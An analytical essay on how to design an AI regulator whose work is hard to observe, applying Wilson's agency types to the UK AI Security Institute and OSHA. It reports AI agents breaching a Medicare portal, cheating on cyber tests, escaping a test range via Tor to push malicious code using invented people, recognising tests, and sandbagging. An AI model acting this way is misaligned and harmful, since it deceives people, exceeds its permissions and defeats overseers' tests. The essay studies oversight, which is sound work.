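# Designing an AI Oversight Agency Whose Work and Results Are Hard to Observe

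## Four kinds of agency, and where an AI regulator falls

An AI oversight agency is a public body that checks whether companies control the risks of the AI systems they build. Depending on the country, its staff may test models, read developers' safety documents, collect incident reports or impose fines. Much of the current interest is in frontier developers, which build the most capable models, and in harms that would be severe but rare.

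Governments are designing such agencies now. On 10 November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company wishing to operate in the country. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and rapidly notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Companies that failed to comply would face fines, though the government has not yet said how large. The plan responds to a breach on 18 June, when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI got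 into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September.

That breach came to light, though late. But such a regulator's main purpose is to prevent harm, and its managers may be unable to see whether their staff do good work or whether that work makes the country safer. Other public agencies have long faced this problem, and the standard account of them dates from 1989.

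### Wilson's classification

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs and outcomes. Outputs are the work that front-line staff do day to day, such as inspections, tests and warnings. Outcomes are the effects of that work on the world, such as a prevented accident.

The word "output" can be confusing because many governments use it for a yearly total. *Social sector productivity* (Tavich, 2017) uses the example of a social worker to separate the two senses. A manager can easily count the children a social worker saw, but Wilson was asking whether the manager can observe what the social worker did with them.

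Two yes-or-no questions give four kinds of agency.

| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe outputs** | Production: the Social Security Administration | Procedural: an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot observe outputs** | Craft: an army at war | Coping: the State Department |

The Social Security Administration pays American state pensions. A manager there can count the cheques and confirm that each one reached the right person for the right amount, so management largely means setting targets and comparing offices. But Jeremy Rabkin points out in *Competency in Administration*, a Law & Liberty essay on Wilson's book, that when performance is easy to track, people are tempted to misreport it. His example is the Veterans Administration, whose staff falsified records to conceal long waits for hospital care.

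Officers in a peacetime army can inspect every rifle and watch every drill, but without a war they cannot learn whether any of this would help win one. Wilson observed that managers in this position focus on means. They write standard procedures and monitor closely whether people follow them, since they can check compliance but not results.

The same army becomes a craft agency when it goes to war. Nobody at headquarters can watch a platoon fighting in a wood at night, but everybody soon learns which side holds the wood. Commanders therefore judge by results and otherwise rely on training and professional pride. Law & Liberty's essay notes that they usually loosen peacetime rules once the fighting starts. One of the examples that opens Wilson's book is the German army of 1940, whose combat units were free to adapt their tactics on the spot and manoeuvred into places where the French did not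 expect them. The shift from peace to war also shows that an agency's name or statute does not fix its type, because the army's type changes with what superiors can see, even though the soldiers and the chain of command stay the same.

### Coping agencies

In a coping agency, managers can observe neither the work nor its results. American diplomats mostly watch and report, and it is hard to tell what one officer's reports contributed to a treaty or to avoiding a war. Wilson also put schools and police patrols in this group. *Professional culture and the coping organization* (Sidorkin, 2012) extends the point to universities. Professors do what they want in their classrooms. Their superiors can visit occasionally or read student evaluations, but both are poor measures, and what students learned is almost impossible to measure. Scholarship is the only part of professors' work that can be measured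 to some extent, so it is the obvious thing for a dean to reward, whatever the effect on teaching.

Wilson advised managers of such agencies to recruit the best people available, try to create conditions that favour good work, and step in when complaints arrive or a crisis breaks out. He acknowledged that they must do all of this with only a limited view of their staff's work and its results.

An employer normally learns whom to hire by seeing how earlier hires turned out. A head teacher or a police chief gets little of that feedback, so they do not really know what a good recruit looks like and rely on degrees, references and interviews. Bad appointments are also hard to undo. Sidorkin writes that even when a university teacher plainly lacks basic teaching skills, consequences are difficult to enforce. Hardly anyone will notice a teacher who is merely mediocre.

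Managers and staff also tend to come into conflict. A patrol officer deals with whoever is in front of her, perhaps a drunk or a quarrelling couple, and sees her job as handling that situation. Her captain, who was not there, hears about it from an angry citizen or a city councillor and has to give them an answer. She expects him to back her, but he cannot know whether she deserves it. He can, however, count traffic tickets. Wilson expected managers in this position to rely on whatever they could count, and their officers to resent this as beside the point.

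So managers end up basing many of their decisions on complaints. A manager learns from a complaint that somebody is unhappy, but not whether the officer did wrong or whether the case is typical. For a safety regulator, complaints also come from an unrepresentative sample of the people affected. A developer whose product launch slips by a month because of a regulator's questions knows whom to blame and can telephone a minister, while the people whom that delay saved from an accident do not know that they were in danger. If managers of an AI regulator wait for complaints, they will probably hear for years that their staff are too strict and then, after a disaster, that their staff were far too lax.

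Wilson did not conclude from this that unwatched officials shirk. *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), an article in The Regulatory Review by his former student John DiIulio, quotes him as saying that when officials are free to choose, their choices reflect the need to manage their workload, the expectations of workplace peers and of "professional colleagues elsewhere", and their own convictions. An AI regulator should take the influence of colleagues seriously, because the professional colleagues of somebody who tests AI models for a government work mostly at the companies that make the models. This is one route to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Wilson edited a volume of case studies of American regulators, written by his former graduate students, and read them as evidence that capture was not inevitable. But the American agencies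 Wilson described face many competing critics, and a small technical office may not.

Wilson told his readers to use the classification "with caution" and warned that they would learn little, if anything, about how to run an agency. Law & Liberty's *Bureaucracy and Some Bureaucracy Problems* lists several of his modest remedies, including giving agency leaders more leeway, encouraging clear missions and judging by results. Judging by results doesn't help with a coping agency, because its results by definition can't be observed.

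The four categories also don't fit most real organisations well, so it makes more sense to classify tasks than whole organisations. When Tavich applied the scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, the ministry's work fell into all four categories. Paying income support to pensioners was production, policy advice was procedural, helping people into work was craft, and child protection was coping. Preventing fraud is part of paying income support, but it called for so much discretion that it did not fit easily with the rest of that task. New Zealand's Public Finance Act, passed in the same year that Wilson published, nonetheless treats every public organisation as a production agency.

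### Why the outcomes of AI safety work are hard to see

Suppose a government tester finds that a new model will help a user attack a power grid, and the developer fixes the fault before release. Crediting the tester with preventing a blackout would require knowing what would have happened without the test. Perhaps no attacker would have tried, or the developer's own staff would have found the fault a week later.

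Effects also arrive late. OpenAI reported the intrusion into the Medicare portal three months after it happened, even though it was a discrete event with a date. A weakness that an examiner overlooks this year may do no harm until somebody works out how to exploit it, and by then the examiner may have changed jobs.

Tavich uses the term co-production for work whose success depends on people outside the agency, and notes that credit for such work is very hard to assign, above all for coping tasks. Regulation is an extreme case. Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, describes the regulated firms as the front line, as airlines are in aviation safety, and says that courts, legislators, professional bodies and foreign regulators also play a part. If nothing goes wrong with AI in Australia over the next decade, both the companies' own engineers and luck could fairly be given credit.

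Rarity is the worst obstacle, and a little arithmetic shows how bad it is. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in any one year, and assume that *p* stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a quiet run leaves open at the usual 95% level, look for the *p* at which such a run would occur only 5% of the time:

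(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It slightly overstates the upper bound for short runs: after ten quiet years it gives 30% a year, while the exact figure is 26%. After thirty years the bound is still between 9% and 10%. To exclude an annual risk of 1%, a regulator needs about 300 quiet years.

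The head of the agency might make the narrower claim that it has reduced the risk, but ten years without an incident would be weak evidence even for that. Suppose the annual risk would be 2% without the agency and is 1% with it, which would be a large improvement. The probability of ten years without an incident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the agency works, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if it does nothing. Such a record is therefore evidence for the lower risk by a factor of only 90/82, or roughly 1.1. A legislator who began at even odds on whether the agency works should move from 50% to about 53%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly three centuries without an incident.

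A disaster would not be much better evidence. Exactly one disaster in ten years is about 1.8 times as likely at a 2% annual risk as at a 1% risk, and the effective agency, with the 1% risk, still has almost a one in ten chance of at least one disaster in a decade. A parliamentary inquiry would probably treat the disaster as stronger evidence against the agency than it is.

If anything, these figures make the regulator's task look easier than it is, because they assume a constant risk. Developers keep replacing their models, so a quiet year with one generation is only limited evidence about the next. Ten countries with ten quiet years each also can't simply count them as a century of evidence, because they all use the same few models and the same flaw could cause trouble in all of them at once.

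Smaller incidents are far more informative. If a country expects ten minor AI incidents a year and records five, that count is more than four times as likely if the true rate has halved as it is if the rate hasn't changed (on the standard Poisson model for counts of independent events). This is a good reason to want incident reports of the kind Australia proposes to require. But the number of reports also falls when companies stop looking for incidents or stop reporting them, and nobody has shown that whatever reduces small incidents also reduces catastrophes. An incident count is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result that matters.

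### Placing an AI regulator

Wilson died in 2012 and did not classify AI regulators. This section applies his scheme to their tasks, and he might have disagreed with the result.

Logging incident reports is procedural. A manager can see whether a report came in on time, whether somebody acknowledged it and whether it went to the right desk, but not whether filing reports has made an accident less likely.

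Investigating an incident is closer to craft. The investigator reads a company's records, interviews engineers and follows hunches, and no manual can prescribe the steps. But others can partly check the result. In a case like the Medicare breach, a good account covers how the agent got in and what it took. Other investigators can go over the same records, and engineers can test whether the proposed repair closes the hole. The work isn't fully craft, because an explained incident is what Tavich would call an intermediate outcome, and the ultimate outcome, a country with fewer serious accidents, remains unobserved.

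Judging a developer's safety claims is coping work. A company submits an argument that its new model is safe enough to release. An examiner reads it, asks questions, perhaps runs some tests, and decides whether it is convincing. A manager can see the meetings and the memo, but a careful examiner and a credulous one may write the same memo. On the arithmetic above, their careers will be over before events show which examiner was careful. Testing does not remove the difficulty, since some models recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

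The coping task is also the most important, because it affects whether a dangerous model reaches the public, but the procedural task produces the numbers the agency can report. Shipton complains that regulators often have to report output data, some of it perverse or unhelpful, when they should be asked whether they met their objectives. An AI regulator judged on such data could look excellent for logging every form on time while its examiners approved models they did not understand.

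### Can the agency pay to see more?

An obvious objection is that what managers can observe depends on how much they spend on monitoring. Wilson treated police patrol as a coping task in 1989, when a sergeant had no way of watching a traffic stop across town. Many sergeants can now replay the stop from a body camera. Wilson also classed schools as coping agencies, yet, as Law & Liberty's essay recounts, he used standardised test scores to show that a single school could do much better under one principal than under another. Somebody had paid for those tests, which made at least part of the school's outcomes visible.

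An AI regulator has many opportunities for such spending. It can record test sessions in full. It can give the same safety claims to two examiners who work separately and see how often they agree. It can also plant known faults in a practice model and count how many each examiner finds, a measure that no police chief in 1989 had for patrol officers.

The objection is right about outputs. With enough money, much of the examiners' work could move from the coping category to the procedural one. The objection is much weaker on outcomes, because no budget can buy 300 years of experience. Measuring outputs also has problems. Planted faults only test whether examiners catch the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. Examiners who know that managers score them on agreement have a reason to give the answer their colleague is likely to give. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that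 a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for meeting it.

### New agency or old?

A government first has to decide who will oversee AI. For a long time, Australia relied on the agencies it already had. The plan in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* left existing regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise them. In July 2026, Andrew Charlton, speaking for the government, still promised to pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", as quoted in Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). The proposal for a dedicated regulator came four months later.

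Dave Kasten, a policy consultant who writes online as davekasten, long believed that a government facing a new threat should move fast and use the agencies it has. After reading Wilson, Kasten is less sure, and suggests that a new agency whose staff want the work may be better for some new jobs, such as dealing with threats from superintelligent programs. On Kasten's reading, officials mostly want to keep doing what they already do rather than gain more power, and they will fight a new mission that clashes with that work, even one that brings money. Staff at the Social Security Administration were happy getting pensions out on time, and even welcomed night and weekend hours. Then Congress gave them disability benefits, which required the adversarial work of deciding who was truly disabled. Deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because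 its leaders saw that nobody could "solve" drug trafficking the way one solves a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two thirds of its budget.

The Social Security story fits the AI case well, since its staff were used to a production task and disliked being given one that depended on contested judgement. A bank or medicines regulator whose staff have settled routines might well treat AI as a nuisance. Still, these are a handful of striking anecdotes, and Wilson gave no count of the agencies that took on new work without fuss. Kasten's model for the new agency, the wartime intelligence services, also deserves some suspicion. Those services were energetic but, as Kasten admits, made more than a few mistakes. Improvisation of that sort works best where people find out about their mistakes, and the staff of an AI regulator may not, however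 enthusiastic they are, because they will still be doing a coping job.

### Three questions for the designers

Whoever runs the new agency will have to decide how to manage examiners whose judgement nobody can check directly. Close monitoring would push them towards the parts of the job that leave a record. Leaving them alone means relying on their training, their convictions, and the norms of a profession they share with the people they examine.

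Another problem is how to stop a measure from displacing its purpose. A developer can learn to write the document that satisfies an examiner, and an examiner can learn to fill the quota that satisfies a manager. Wilson's examples included American workplace safety inspectors who wrote up clear-cut but minor violations and neglected health hazards that were more serious and harder to measure.

Legitimacy is acceptance by the public, courts, legislators and firms that an agency has the right to decide. Shipton argues that a regulator also needs credibility, which is confidence that the system achieves its purpose. Discretion makes both harder to win. The second Law & Liberty essay faults Wilson for dwelling on what officials fail to do when the greater worry is how much they can do with little legislative control. An examiner who can delay a product on a judgement call is a fair example of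 that worry. The usual defence of such power is that it gets results. The head of an AI regulator can point to ten years without a disaster, but a sceptical legislator may reply that, if the annual risk were 2% without the agency, there would have been an 82% chance of the same record anyway.

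## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testing without regulatory power

Britain already has a public body that does the testing part of an AI regulator's job. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff examine the most capable models, often before release, and report what they find. They cannot fine a company, delay a launch or demand to see a model. AISI's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a government ministry.

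AISI is well funded by the standards of British AI oversight. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put its allocation at £400 million up to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. The paper also urged AISI to publish more about its funding and spending. In May 2024 AISI reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers, having hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has drawn top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. In this field, following Wilson's advice to recruit the best people available means hiring from the same small profession that builds the models.

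### From access to report

AISI relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Through these it can test models before the public can use them, and sometimes versions that will never be released. Developers normally fit a model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour such as help with a cyberattack. They can switch these off for AISI so that its testers see the model's full capabilities.

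A typical cyber test takes place on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. The tester gives an AI agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works through many steps alone. Other teams at AISI test whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons, how well it persuades people, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it would work against its operators.

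The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. AISI has found that allowing an agent more computing power changes its measured ability, so a tester who sets the limit too low will underestimate what the agent can do. Scores can also overstate ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, and an agent that cheats may get credit for a skill it never used. Staff therefore have to read the transcripts, with software to help them find the relevant passages.

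AISI works with developers on the weaknesses it finds, publishes some results, and occasionally tests a model jointly with its American counterpart. It also advises ministers. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

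### What a minister or an outsider can check

A minister can count the models AISI tested and check whether each report arrived before the launch. AISI can also report how many weaknesses its staff found, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite "dozens" as evidence that it is highly effective. But this count of outputs doesn't show how much harm the work prevented.

Outsiders can check more of AISI's testing method than they can of most inspectorates' methods. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and several other national institutes and independent testers have adopted it. A university laboratory can run a published test on any model it can buy access to. But only a small group can use unreleased models with their filters off, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that matter most.

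A minister also cannot easily tell good testing from bad. One tester may spend a month trying different prompts and tools, another may run the standard script over a weekend, and both may report that a model could not complete an attack. A specialist who read the transcripts could probably tell the difference, but most of the specialists work for AISI or the companies, so a prime minister who wants a second opinion on AISI has few people to ask outside the companies. When Burnham told the committee about the letter, he said he had also drawn on conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic.

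### Why a clean result is ambiguous

Even a specialist with the full transcript faces the further problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts these with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can. An alignment test has to establish what the model will choose to do, and a model that recognises the test may choose differently from how it would in real use.

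A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unsafe model would sabotage its user's work in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises one, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of all tests, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Since a safe model passes every time, the clean record favours "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of about 170 in the first case and only 1.7 in the second. The tester would need about 1,000 tests in the second case to get evidence as strong as in the first, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

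Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage. This result is much less reassuring if the models could tell that the tasks were staged, and the testers don't know whether they could. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

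AISI has also studied what a test environment reveals to the AI agent inside it. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment didn't measure how often models recognise ordinary tests, but it makes it hard to assume that they rarely do.

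### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent on a cyber range had reached the real internet. It had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

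AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

The testers had made some of this possible by switching off the filters and leaving internet access open so that the agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits, but the agent also broke those limits when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier, weaker models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

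The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until general network monitoring raised an alert three days later. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, which is the most uncomfortable detail for anyone designing a regulator. Section 1 described managers who cannot see what their front-line staff do, and in this case the staff could not see what their own test was doing either. They contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, which is impressive, but they then had to audit past tests for similar behaviour that they might have missed.

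A testing agency runs powerful models with their protections removed, so an accident could start in its own laboratory. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It also said it would work with METR, an American evaluator, on an outside review.

AISI also learned a good deal about the models from the incident. In October both AISI and Anthropic published analyses of Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who belonged to the test. It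 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

Here evaluation awareness makes a bad result, rather than a good one, hard to interpret. A developer could argue that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was in a test, and that it would never treat real people that way. This is a poor excuse for Mythos 5, because in the replays it attacked at nearly the same rate whether or not it had been told that the victim was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because testers would otherwise discount evidence of what a model did on the basis of its own unreliable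 account of its beliefs.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The two teams therefore could not agree on whether the models had become safer, even though both had expertise and access that ministers lack.

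### How tests wear out

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that tests of AI are bound to become less reliable. They start from Goodhart's law, which American workplace safety inspectors illustrated when they pursued the violations that were easy to count. Once a test affects a company's reputation or its right to sell, the company builds models that do well on it. Volkswagen's engineers did this with cars, writing software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. An AI company could cheat in the same way, but Gasser and colleagues think the greater danger is that models learn to perform for the test without human instruction.

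A model does not change during an ordinary pre-release test. Adaptation comes later, if the developer trains a successor on similar tasks or if the questions leak into training data. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate how directly this happens when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. Leaks do happen, and they cite OpenAI's admission that several standard tests had got into GPT-4's training data. But an agency can slow the process by keeping its tests private, which isn't possible with a public benchmark.

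The direction of the error also matters for a safety agency, because decay makes models look safer than they are on tests for dangerous capabilities or bad conduct, where a low score gets the product released. On public benchmarks, decay instead makes models look more capable than they are, which disappoints buyers.

Gasser and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Testers should use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score. A hiring system, for example, might need separate measures of accuracy, of equal treatment between groups and of stability when the applicants change.
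- Every major test should carry an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless somebody shows that it still works.
- A standing review should check whether each test still tracks the risk it was designed for, with independent reviewers and several evaluators whose incentives differ.

Using several measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass an honesty test, a sabotage test and a security test for that reason alone, and the agreement between the results would wrongly increase confidence in the model. A useful second measure has to be of a different kind, such as reports of what models do after release, or methods that examine a model's internal workings. AISI does research on the latter.

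Expiry dates are a better idea, and AISI's own incident is the best argument for them. Staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 open internet access, relying on a judgement made when models were weaker that the risk was acceptable. They were too slow to revisit that judgement. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. An expiry date similarly gives a busy team a reason to check whether a test is still adequate, even when nobody is complaining about it.

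But somebody then has to decide whether the old test is still valid, and it isn't obvious what they would compare it with. An examining board can check whether pupils with high marks do well at university. To check a test of catastrophic risk in the same way, a regulator would need a record of catastrophes. Gasser and colleagues list warning signs for reviewers to watch, including sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, top models bunching together, and leaks into training data. Reviewers can see these signs in test results and training records, but they are ambiguous, since scores also bunch near the top when every model has really become safer. The most informative sign on the list is a gap between test scores and real-world outcomes, which a regulator of rare disasters will seldom see.

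Their closing example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. The mirror had passed its tests before launch because the testing instruments were badly calibrated. Gasser and colleagues take this as a warning about trusting one's tools. But NASA discovered the fault within weeks because the photographs were blurred, so in Wilson's terms the outcome was visible. An AI regulator with a faulty test may see no sign of the fault for years, and the first sign may be a disaster.

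The people best placed to notice a test's decay earlier all have some reason to miss it. Developers know what went into training and can see how customers use the model, but they benefit when the model passes. The testers know the test's weaknesses, but they built it. Foreign institutes are more independent, but several use AISI's software and may share its blind spots.

An agency can get round part of this by setting up cases where the right answer is already known. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in some models and another team tries to find out which ones have it. The organisers know which models are flawed, so they can see when a detection method fails without waiting for an accident. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.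 Like the planted faults in section 1, an auditing game covers only the flaws that somebody thought of planting.

Real incidents can also help show whether simulations track real conduct. AISI gained some evidence that they do when its simulated replays reproduced what Mythos 5 had done on the live internet. Such evidence is rare and valuable, though the original conduct also took place during a test. By late September, AISI was also using simulated attacks on software projects to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that it made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

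### Should AISI become a regulator?

In 2024 the British government was drafting a bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute supported independence for AISI but firmly opposed giving it regulatory powers. It compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, which people trust on measurement because it does nothing else. It argued that AISI needs similar trust to work productively with industry, and that enforcing rules would undermine that trust. If a new regulator proved necessary, the government could create one separately.

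An engineer who explains a model's weaknesses to a researcher may say much less to an official who can fine her employer. Even if a law required the company to hand over the model, it could hardly make the staff volunteer where they would look for problems.

Enforcement powers also have a scientific drawback, because tests decay and an agency with such powers has much more to lose by admitting that one has failed. Gasser and colleagues want agencies to expect their measures to fail, learn from the failures and revise the measures. A research institute that discovers a flaw in its own test publishes a paper, but a regulator has to worry about every approval and fine that relied on the test, and about the companies that will appeal.

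In its 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute argued that restrictive regulation was not yet justified because frontier systems posed only limited security risks. This part of its case now looks weak. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the committee that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. AISI also got neither the powers nor the independence. The same paper had warned that an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, lost effectiveness because it never became independent as planned.

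People who want AISI to have legal powers can point to September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked them not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had finished their own tests. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI's main work is testing models before release, but it had no right to object. The American government later reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

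A British law would not have settled that dispute, because Parliament cannot overrule the White House. It could have made sales in Britain conditional on a test, much as Australia plans to make its safety standards a condition of operating there. A company would then have had to choose between annoying Washington and losing British customers, and nobody knows which it would have chosen. The case for a legal requirement is stronger when a company withholds a model for its own reasons, because no other government would oppose the law.

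An institute that relies on goodwill for access to a developer's next model may also be gentler in what it says about the current one. AISI's published record does not look gentle, since within two months it reported alarming conduct by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but readers can judge only what AISI chose to publish.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the 17 days that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British market in private AI testing, set requirements that an accreditation body could certify firms against, and do more research on verification. These changes would make AISI more secure, but the government would not learn much from them about an unreleased model that a company preferred not to share.

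A more promising arrangement would be for Parliament to give a separate regulator the power to demand models and penalise companies that refuse, while AISI runs the tests and publishes its methods. AISI's researchers could then admit that a test had failed without having to defend a fine. This division would protect cooperation less well, because companies would soon realise that anything they told AISI could quickly reach the regulator.

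## US workplace safety inspectors: counting violations instead of hazards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Its inspectors can enter American workplaces, cite employers who break its rules and propose fines. In 1970 Congress passed the law that OSHA enforces, promising workers "safe and healthful working conditions". By the end of 1977 a president from each party had complained about the agency.

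OSHA is responsible for both safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls and crushed hands, and health, which means preventing the diseases that follow years of breathing asbestos or solvents. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Government comes to the workplace*, accidents at work killed more than 14,000 Americans a year when Congress debated the law that created OSHA, and occupational disease may have killed as many as 100,000. The disease figure was extrapolated from a single study, but even a fifth of it would have exceeded the number of accident deaths. OSHA nonetheless spent its early years mostly on accidents.

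### Why inspectors preferred visible faults

Wilson thought that inspectors favoured safety over health because safety faults are easier to deal with. If a worker falls from a platform that has no railing and breaks a leg, everybody can see the cause, and the agency can write a rule requiring a railing. If a worker in a chemical plant develops cancer fifteen years after starting there, nobody can be sure that the plant caused it, and experts will disagree about the remedy. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that even an observant worker would probably not notice that a substance raises the risk of lung cancer 20 years later by one percentage point, so there may be no complaint to prompt an inspection.

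Noble (1986), in *Liberalism at Work*, found that health never accounted for more than 20% of OSHA's inspections, while faults in machinery and its guards regularly made up over a quarter of all violations. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford, almost every violation that inspectors cited was minor. Supervisors could always count citations, but they could not see whether a factory had become healthier. Levin, a former Labor Department lawyer, wrote in *The Limits of OSHA Reform* (1979) that inspectors still had "strong motives to cite long lists of violations" as evidence of good work.

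Incentives explain only part of this, because OSHA also had few health rules relative to safety rules. In 1975 the head of its standards office estimated that about 98% of the agency's standards dealt with safety. Most of them specified physical details, such as the height of a railing, which an inspector can check in one visit. Health rules more often set a limit on exposure, so exposure has to be measured. Under a proposed rule on benzene, measurement alone would have cost about $40 million in the first year. Even inspectors who didn't care how many citations they issued would have struggled to cite many health violations.

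### What the trivial citations cost

Within a month of its creation, OSHA adopted about 4,400 standards from older federal rules and voluntary codes written by private bodies. Employers had been free to ignore the trivial parts of those codes, but OSHA could now fine them for having a toilet seat of the wrong shape. About 140 rules covered portable wooden ladders. Another rule banned ice in drinking water, a precaution dating from when people cut ice from polluted rivers.

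The fines were tiny, averaging $37.49 per violation in 1976, and OSHA's inspectors reached fewer than 2% of workplaces that year. Most employers therefore had little reason to comply before an inspection, and the few who were inspected could reasonably feel singled out. *In Search of OSHA* (Harter, 1977) reported that members of Congress heard more complaints about OSHA than about any other agency. Unions were also unhappy because they saw no fall in injuries or disease.

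Congress held over 100 oversight hearings on OSHA between 1973 and 1976. It then barred the agency from fining any employer with fewer than eleven minor violations in an inspection. This gave inspectors who wanted to impose a fine a reason to look for an eleventh minor violation. In 1978 the Senate passed an amendment that might have exempted almost 70% of the worksites OSHA covered, but Congress dropped it at the end of the session. OSHA revoked 982 of its standards that year because they were irrelevant to safety.

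Levin argued that OSHA needed to show significant results to win political legitimacy, and that without results on safety, where outcomes were at least measurable, its newer campaign on health would lose credibility too. But the rate of serious injuries rose by 15% between 1972 and 1977, and deaths were too rare to judge the agency by in the short run. OSHA took credit for a fall in injuries in 1975. As Nichols and Zeckhauser observed, it had been less eager to accept responsibility for the earlier rises, and injuries typically fall during recessions, as in 1975.

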